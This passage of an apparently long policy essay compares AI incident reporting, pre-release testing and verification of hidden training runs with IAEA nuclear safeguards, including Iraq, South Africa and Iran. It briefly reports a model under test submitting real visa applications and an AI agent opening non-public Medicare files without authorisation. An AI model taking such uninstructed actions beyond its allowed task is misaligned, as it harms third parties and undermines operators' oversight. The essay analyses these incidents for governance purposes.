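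Some of this secrecy is justified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not the number of models tested or how long the reviews took. Hickok also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. De Mooy would have officials publish yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, and would let a developer release its model if the review period expired without a decision.

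Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and De Mooy thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. This pressure works best on large American companies that need the government's goodwill. A small laboratory that the government has never heard of can ignore the framework much more easily.

The administration took a tougher line in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then told developers to disclose incidents immediately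 and called this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalties or means of checking compliance.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Two days later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration by the task force, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A developer that ignored the demand might lose favour with the government, but it would remain a lawful outsider.

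These gaps also limit what governments can tell each other. Delo points out that the planned exchange of incident reports between the United States and China needs information that leading companies in both countries do not currently provide. China's government has broad powers over its companies, but many of the country's best technical experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's strongest models.

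### American models and British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release through voluntary arrangements with their developers. In September 2026, developers released several models that it had not tested. Anthropic gave similar American bodies access to Claude Mythos 5.1 but launched it on 1 September without giving it to AISI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it was released. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

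Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

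These developers were at least partly monitored in the United States but operated outside monitoring in Britain. American authorities had an opportunity to examine the models before release, although outsiders cannot check what they tested or found. Britain had no such opportunity with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to approved partners. British testers could presumably use Opus 5.5 once it was on sale, but that was too late to influence the release, and the public version would have had its safeguards switched on. Neither company broke a British rule, because no British law required them to submit a model.

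It would be unfair to call the companies evasive over the later models, since their own government asked them not to share them. The United States reversed its position in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. Britain could make testing a condition of sale, but this would not help if the US government forbade the company to submit its model.

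### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September, at least ten weeks later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it that month. Business Standard describes it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own.

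On the public facts, the delay probably did not breach any duty to Australia. The table compares the main rules that might have applied.

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Who would have received it? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty to report AI incidents | No one |
| California SB 53 | Probably not, unless the case met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
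| New York RAISE Act | No, because it had not taken effect | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly | The EU's AI Office |
| Australian privacy law | Probably not from OpenAI, because the duty falls on whoever holds the data | Australia's privacy regulator and the people affected |

California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. They would be unlikely to require a report about a few opened files.

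The EU rules are harder to apply. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Medicare breach probably does not qualify. But signatories to the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that a model was involved. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about Hugging Face. If the Medicare breach was serious enough, OpenAI may have had to report it to the EU too, but this would not have required it to tell Australia.

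Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation holding the information to notify the regulator and the people affected, because its drafters had to assume that an intruder would not report itself. The law works poorly in this case because Medicare's administrators could not report a breach they did not know about, and the company best placed to discover it had no clear duty to tell them. Australia's criminal laws against unauthorised access to data do not set a deadline for telling the victim either, since they concern the access itself and generally require intent.

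When OpenAI discovered the access also matters, because reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. If it knew in June and waited until September to tell the government, it behaved much worse than if it found the access in its logs in September and reported it within days. Either way, Medicare's administrators lost weeks in which they could have fixed the weakness and checked whether anyone else had used it.

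In October, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published guidance listing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. Opening the Medicare files would probably count if nobody had instructed the agent to do so. It would not count if an attacker had planted instructions on a web page that the agent read, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed. The distinction is useful for engineers, who need to know what went wrong, but Medicare would need an equally quick warning in either case. A legal duty to notify victims should therefore depend on the unauthorised access, not on who or what prompted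 it.

### Three gaps in nuclear safeguards

Governments deliberately left similar gaps in nuclear safeguards. The largest is that IAEA inspection is voluntary for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American and British competitors would not be inspected. In December 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to open American nuclear facilities to inspection, except those directly significant to national security. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed in later decades.

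These offers made the treaty easier to accept, but they led to few inspections. The IAEA chooses which eligible sites to visit, and it visits only a small share because a state that already has weapons can lawfully make more. As a result, no outside body has a verified account of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the five states hold for weapons. This would make any future agreement to reduce these stocks harder to check.

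States with very little nuclear material have a different exemption, the small quantities protocol, which the IAEA introduced in the early 1970s. It suspends most safeguards duties for a state that stays below limits such as one kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The aim was to avoid spending the IAEA's limited budget on inspecting countries with no nuclear industry, and to spare those countries the paperwork. But under the original version a state did not have to submit an initial inventory or accept routine inspections, so the agency could not easily check whether the state qualified.

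The uranium limit was also high. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant that left 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste could turn this into roughly 46 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity. But a state would first need such a plant, and putting nuclear material into it would end the exemption.

In 2005 the IAEA's board tightened the protocol by requiring an inventory and restoring the right to inspect. It also stopped offering the protocol to states that had or planned a nuclear facility. The changes applied to states with the old version only if they agreed. The board had approved the old version for Saudi Arabia just three months earlier, and the kingdom kept it while building its first research reactor and did not ask to give it up until 2024.

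States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons may still want nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, drafted in 1971, lets them withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, including naval fuel. Countries such as Italy and the Netherlands had been interested in naval reactors, and no navy wanted inspectors to learn its submarines' secrets.

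No country used this exclusion for 50 years, so it seemed to do little harm. In September 2021, Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. American and British naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, and one submarine can carry enough for several bombs. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it plans to receive its reactors as sealed units. The greater danger is that another country could cite this precedent while enriching its own fuel, then divert some of it to weapons during a long period without normal inspections.

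These exemptions still leave the IAEA with some information, as the table shows.

| Nuclear exemption | What the IAEA still learns | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary inspection in weapon states | Which civilian sites it may choose to inspect | A developer that can decline testing by CAISSI |
| Small quantities | Under the 2005 version, the state's inventory and any plans for a nuclear facility | A developer below a compute threshold |
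| Naval fuel | The amount and composition of the material withdrawn | A model used only inside the company |

Naval fuel is the most useful comparison for AI. A state that withdraws nuclear material from safeguards to fuel a submarine must tell the IAEA how much it is withdrawing, but does not have to reveal the submarine's design. A company could likewise tell a regulator that it is using a model above a certain threshold in-house without revealing how it trained the model. Saudi Arabia kept the weaker terms of its small quantities protocol for almost two decades after the IAEA decided they were inadequate, so an AI exemption should expire unless the regulator renews it.

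### Confidentiality and mandatory disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. A detailed account of an attack could help others repeat it before the victim fixes the flaw, and a description of a training method could help competitors. Reports to a regulator could also leak. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it is entirely possible that China's government is already stealing model weights from American companies. A government database with details of every frontier model would give spies another target.

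As with capability tests, companies may be less candid about incidents if the government can use their reports against them. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications, and a company that expected a lawsuit or a ban might have looked less carefully for such incidents. But voluntary disclosure has the same problem, since a company can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

Most of these arguments justify keeping reports confidential but not withholding them from a regulator. California already exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from its public-records law. To know that a company has a dangerous model in-house, a regulator needs the results of capability tests and a description of the safeguards, but not the most sensitive material, such as the weights or the training code.

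The case for mandatory disclosure is that companies cannot be expected to choose impartially which of their failures to disclose. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A regulator that received reports from every developer could notice when two companies had the same problem and warn victims whom the developer had not contacted. But it could not learn from reports alone why an incident happened, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

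A fairly narrow duty would deal with the worst gaps. Developers, whatever their revenue, would have to confidentially notify a regulator of any in-house model that passed a compute threshold or showed a dangerous capability in tests. If their agents entered an outside system without permission, they would also have to warn its owner within a few days of finding out. Complying would cost a large developer very little compared with training the model. A broader duty to report every odd action by an agent would be less useful, because an agency the size of CAISSI could not read all the reports.

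Wiblin sees signs that the new Congress might have a supermajority for mandatory incident reporting to Congress. It might need one to override a presidential veto, which would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The administration seems to prefer incentives. Its task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That account comes from Emergent, a software vendor, and would need confirmation. Some protection would encourage candour, but it should only stop regulators from punishing a company for reporting, not excuse the company from compensating its victims.

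## Members that conceal activity or break the rules

People discussing a suspected rule-breaker in a regime often confuse four findings: that the member reported late or wrongly, that inspectors cannot verify its reports, that it left some activity undeclared, and that it is in non-compliance. The other members have to decide how serious the problem is, and that depends on which finding the accusers can prove. For example, inspectors might be unable to verify a country's reports only because of a war.

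### Four findings

A late or mistaken report is usually the least serious violation. A nuclear plant might file its accounts a month late or misread a scale, and inspectors would normally ask for a correction. Similarly, an AI company might expect a training run to use 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then discover that it used 1.1 × 10^24, over the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The draft requires a member that finds an oversized run to report it, stop it if it is still going, and get approval before resuming.

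Inspectors may be unable to tell whether a member's report is true because the member refused access or lost its records, or because fighting made the inspectors leave. A failure to verify can still have legal consequences. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the IAEA's standard text, lets the agency's board report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, and the board does not have to show that any has.

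Undeclared activity is material, equipment or work that a member had a duty to report but did not. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. They had also separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s.

Non-compliance is a designated body's formal judgement that a member has broken its obligations. The IAEA's board called South Korea's failures a serious concern but did not find non-compliance. The quantities were small, and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. Critics saw a double standard in favour of an American ally. They had a point, because no written rule sets how much undeclared activity amounts to non-compliance.

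| Finding | Nuclear example | AI example | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or mistaken report | An accounting error at a fuel plant | A training run that exceeds its estimate | Ask for a correction |
| Inability to verify | Iran's uranium stockpile since June 2025 | A data centre with missing records of its work | Ask for records and access |
| Undeclared activity | South Korea's laser experiments | A large chip cluster missing from the register | Inspect and ask for an explanation |
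| Non-compliance | Iraq in 1991 | A European Commission decision that a developer broke the AI Act | Order a remedy, then consider penalties |

### How the IAEA decides

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board consists of 35 member governments and can find a state in non-compliance by a majority of those voting for or against. It must then call on the state to correct the problem immediately. It must also report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

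If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the IAEA's board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of supplied material and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties are mild for a country willing to do without the agency's help. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

A finding of non-compliance does not have to lead to punishment. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had a secret nuclear weapons programme and agreed to give it up. Three months later the board found it in non-compliance, but reported this to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. This was sensible, because governments are more likely to admit violations if earlier admissions were treated well.

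Some critics object that governments vote on whether a member has broken the rules, so the votes may follow alliances. But a finding against a member can lead to sanctions, and governments would be unlikely to leave that decision to inspectors. The IAEA's compromise is that its staff report the facts and its board judges them. An AI agency could do the same and publish the staff's technical report, so outsiders could see whether the vote matched the evidence.

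### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found it there. Meanwhile, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. One method used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes, as the United States had done during the Second World War.

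The inspectors missed this work because routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared facilities. Their accounts could be entirely correct without covering a building next door. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used it to look for an undeclared site, and it had little information about where to look.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave much wider access to inspectors, who also had satellite images and information from a defector. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of the electromagnets. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in early July, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 18 July.

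The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, was largely a response to this failure. A state that accepts it has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and its nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit buildings on these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also take swabs, which may reveal microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the material is gone.

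The Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, but it does not let inspectors search wherever they like. If they ask to take samples at an undeclared location, the state can propose another way to answer their question. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres could miss activity elsewhere, as the inspectors at Tuwaitha did.

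### South Africa's past production

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 with a stock of highly enriched uranium that no inspector had measured. The IAEA had to check whether the country had declared all of it, so inspectors tried to reconstruct how much the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba had produced before it closed in 1990.

They could do this because uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to leave it in either the product or the waste. If F is the amount of natural uranium fed into the plant, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the amount of product is:

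P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

For example, a hypothetical plant might enrich 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, to 90%. It would make about 458 kilograms of product if its waste contained 0.30% uranium-235, and about 403 kilograms if the waste contained 0.35%. The difference of 55 kilograms is enough for two bombs by the IAEA's measure, even though the waste figures differ by only 0.05 percentage points.

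The IAEA's first calculation for South Africa's uranium enrichment plant did not balance, and inspectors spent much of the next two years examining the plant's operating records. In March 1993 President F.W. de Klerk publicly disclosed the six bombs that South Africa had dismantled before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material but not the weapons it no longer had, so he was not admitting a breach. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, examined the dismantling records and supervised the destruction of test shafts in the Kalahari. It concluded that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

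This conclusion depended heavily on South Africa's cooperation. The government offered access to any site at any time, within reason, and its engineers could explain the records. An AI developer that joined a regime late could offer similar help. Its chip purchases and electricity bills would put an upper limit on how much training it had done, but they would not show how many copies of a model it had kept.

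### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The construction was not clearly a breach, because the rule Iran then followed did not require it to provide a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had clearly broken other rules, for example by failing to report uranium it imported from China in 1991.

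By November 2003 the IAEA had documented many such failures. The board criticised Iran but did not find it non-compliant, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it. After those talks broke down, the board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council told Iran to stop some nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions, which the 2015 nuclear deal suspended, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

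The second finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the board told Iran in five resolutions to meet its obligations and answer the agency's questions (IAEA, 2025). The director general reported in May 2025 that several questions remained unresolved. On 12 June the board adopted another resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN News, 2025).

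In the resolution, the board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution "legally flawed", arguing that the agency had no evidence of non-compliance or diversion, according to a statement from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026). He was right that the board had not found a diversion to weapons, but a state can break its agreement without diverting anything, by failing to declare or explain material.

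Inspectors stopped work the next day, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The two findings have since become harder to distinguish, because Iran's earlier failures and the loss of access after the attacks now appear in the same resolutions. The IAEA director general's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, still treats them separately. According to the report, the agency cannot verify how much uranium Iran has stockpiled, how many centrifuges it has or whether it has stopped enrichment. The unanswered questions from before the war are in their own chapter.

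According to the same report, Iran has not followed the newer reporting rule, modified Code 3.1, since February 2021. The rule requires a state to submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build, so the IAEA has no early designs for the reactors Iran has announced.

Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of it is still at one site but does not know what happened to the rest.

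The board took almost 15 months to report its 2025 finding to the Security Council. In June 2026 it passed another resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which left the timing of that report open. It reported Iran on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association expects the Council not to act because Russia and China, which voted against the report, can veto any action.

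Iran had still not restored normal inspections in November. It told the agency that monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but promised to resume its duties when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The danger is a plausible reason for delaying visits to bombed sites, but a weaker excuse for withholding written reports or keeping inspectors away from the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the 2025 attacks did not affect.

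The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June 2026 the agency did not even know exactly where the plant was, which shows that a declaration is of little use if nobody can check it.

In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Five days later, Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the board that Iran had provided no information about its declared material and facilities since June 2025. He suggested "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*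 (2026). So Iran is in non-compliance and the agency cannot verify what material Iran has, but the board has not found that Iran diverted material to a bomb.

### Evidence of hidden training

Inspectors would have to search for undeclared data centres and for forbidden AI training runs inside declared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to do this. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no access to the suspected country. Others need that country's approval or depend on rules about advanced hardware.

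| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who received chips and whether any are missing | What the chips computed |
| Satellite images and power use | That a large data centre exists and is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| On-site checks | How many chips are there and whether the declared work is real | What is happening at unknown sites |
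| Interviews and whistleblowers | What a project is for and where it is | Whether the source is right |

Chip records are the best place to start looking for covert data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory because the data centres themselves may be hard to find. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Later, chips might report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though this would require better protection against tampering.

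Power use can help find a large site. An H100 and its share of the servers and cooling need roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 would use about 14 megawatts, as much as nearly 12,000 American homes. That much demand is easy to notice on an electricity grid, but other industries use as much. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could reliably show what chips were computing, although brief access to the code would make the task easier.

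Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could use a method similar to the uranium balance in South Africa. They would start with the total chip time available, subtract the time spent on work they had verified, and check whether enough remained for a forbidden run. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for just over 90% of the chip time to rule out such a run that month.

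Inspectors could verify that work by repeating a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart point out that this requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which would be difficult to arrange. A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still be used to answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart discuss still need years of development, but physical access can often replace them if governments allow it.

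People may be the best source of information on undeclared sites. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, which the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik described to British officials after he defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. Hidden AI projects might depend on a small number of specialists. MIRI cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

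The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, and their family members at risk. Members would have to offer them asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting. These protections are worth having even without a treaty, because they require few resources and people who report can reveal a project's purpose, which satellite images cannot show.

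Training is at least a fairly promising target for verification because it uses large, fixed facilities. Harack (2025) writes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

### Which nuclear tools could transfer

To verify states' nuclear activities, the IAEA compares what a state reports, what inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources such as news articles and satellite images. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it, and how soon it could start.

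| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of model releases, research, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

Krawec rates the open-source database highest because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day and uses AI to rank it by relevance, and analysts then check the entries. Voluntary reporting needs willing companies, and hardware lists rate low because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

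These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, and rating the tools by how much they would reveal might produce a different order. A public database could contain a rumour about a secret data centre, but inspectors could compare a hardware list with a manufacturer's sales records. Krawec's low rating may also be too pessimistic for individual countries, because a national government could require hardware lists from companies on its territory without waiting for an international agency.

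### Challenge inspections and disputes

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where one member suspects another of breaking the rules. In the MIRI draft, a member with credible information about dangerous AI activity can request one from the treaty's agency. A majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council must approve the request, and no country has a veto. The host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until they enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

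The draft also protects the host country. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection must approve the members of the inspection team, and the agency keeps lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid delay. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule for starting an inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested one. A request is a public accusation, so governments may keep quiet when they are unsure or want to protect a source. The AI agency might use its power more often if it also inspected some sites at random, because a visit would then not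 imply that the host was under suspicion.

The draft's dispute procedure begins more gently. A member that suspects another must notify it and the agency, and the suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can collect evidence or order an inspection. After a finding of violation, the council can demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. These steps are well suited to separating mistakes from breaches.

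Two other provisions in the draft allow action before anyone has found a violation. If the agency decides that it cannot adequately verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. This might be justified for a huge data centre whose owner refused to cooperate, but it would be harsh if the monitoring equipment had merely failed. The council also reviews a member's use of force only afterwards, so a country could attack a data centre before any violation had been established.

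### False alarms and the standard of proof

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false accusations when violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, inspectors monitor 200 sites, two of which are breaking the rules. Their test detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, it would flag about ten innocent sites and about two violators.

On average, the test will flag 1.8 of the two violators and 9.9 of the 198 innocent sites. That makes about 12 flagged sites, each with only about a 15% chance of being guilty, even if the test is described as "90% accurate".

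A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. The table assumes that each further test has the same error rates and that inspectors apply it to the sites still under suspicion.

| Stage | Violators still suspected | Innocent sites still suspected | Chance that a suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| After one alarm | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
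| After two alarms | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |
| After three alarms | 1.5 | 0.02 | 98% |

Each extra test also clears some of the guilty, and after three rounds inspectors have missed about a quarter of them. The improvement depends on the evidence being independent. Three satellite images of the same building could all mislead an analyst in the same way, but a missing chip shipment and an engineer's testimony probably would not share an error.

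How sure inspectors should be depends on what they plan to do. If acting against an innocent site does harm C, and acting against a guilty one prevents harm L, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above C / (C + L). If L is 50 units, an inspection that would do one unit of harm if the site were innocent is worthwhile above a probability of about 2%, but sanctions that would do 50 units of harm to an innocent country need a probability above 50%. The 15% chance of guilt after one alarm would therefore justify an inspection but not sanctions. If all 12 flagged sites were in one country, the agency could visit every one within the MIRI draft's yearly limit.

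The argument for early force is strong only when inspectors cannot get in and waiting is very dangerous. MIRI could object that L is practically infinite if a missed violation might end humanity, which would push the required probability close to zero. But that reasoning would justify attacking all 12 sites, at least ten of which are innocent on average. It also leaves out inspecting first, which would prevent most of the same harm while doing much less damage.

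An inability to verify is a good reason to keep looking, but it should not count as proof of undeclared activity. American and British leaders made this mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they treated Iraq's failure to account fully for its old weapons programmes as evidence that it still had them. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and none turned up after the invasion.

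### Powers to demand information

No AI agency can order a challenge inspection today, but some regulators can demand information from companies. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

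The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false or incomplete answer to a formal request is enough for a fine, even if the model is safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can then appeal to the EU's courts. These are better protections than a state has before the IAEA's board.

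For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. For a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, it would be €15 million, much less than the estimated $140 million cost of renting chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP. If such a laboratory planned to sell in Europe, an order to withdraw the model might worry it more. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

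The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules by early December. Its August questions to companies were only an early step.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings since.

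The FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

The FTC has no general authority over dangerous capabilities, but it can act against deception, or against poor security that causes consumers substantial harm. It would find it much harder to act against a company that said nothing about a dangerous in-house model. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

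## Withdrawal, and the ability to build without having built

A member that no longer wants inspectors can leave the regime openly instead of deceiving them. It may keep the material, equipment and skills it acquired while other members trusted it. A threshold state, which could build a nuclear weapon quickly but as far as anyone knows has not, causes a similar worry without leaving the regime or breaking any rule. In both cases, other governments want to know how long they would have to respond.

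### The right to leave the NPT

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to every other member and to the UN Security Council, and identify those events.

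The treaty gives nobody the authority to reject the explanation. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that each member judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. Customary law may require it to judge in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for checking whether it did. The other members' main protection is therefore the notice period. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that this period was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace. The Council can impose sanctions even if the withdrawal is lawful, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

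Leaving the NPT also ends most inspection, because a state's standard safeguards agreement lasts only while the state is a member. A state could build a reactor under inspection, give notice, and three months later use the plutonium for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Some suppliers guard against this in their own agreements. The United States, for example, generally reserves the right to demand its nuclear exports back if the buyer tests a weapon or ends its safeguards agreement, but such terms don't help when the state built the reactor itself.

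### North Korea's two notices

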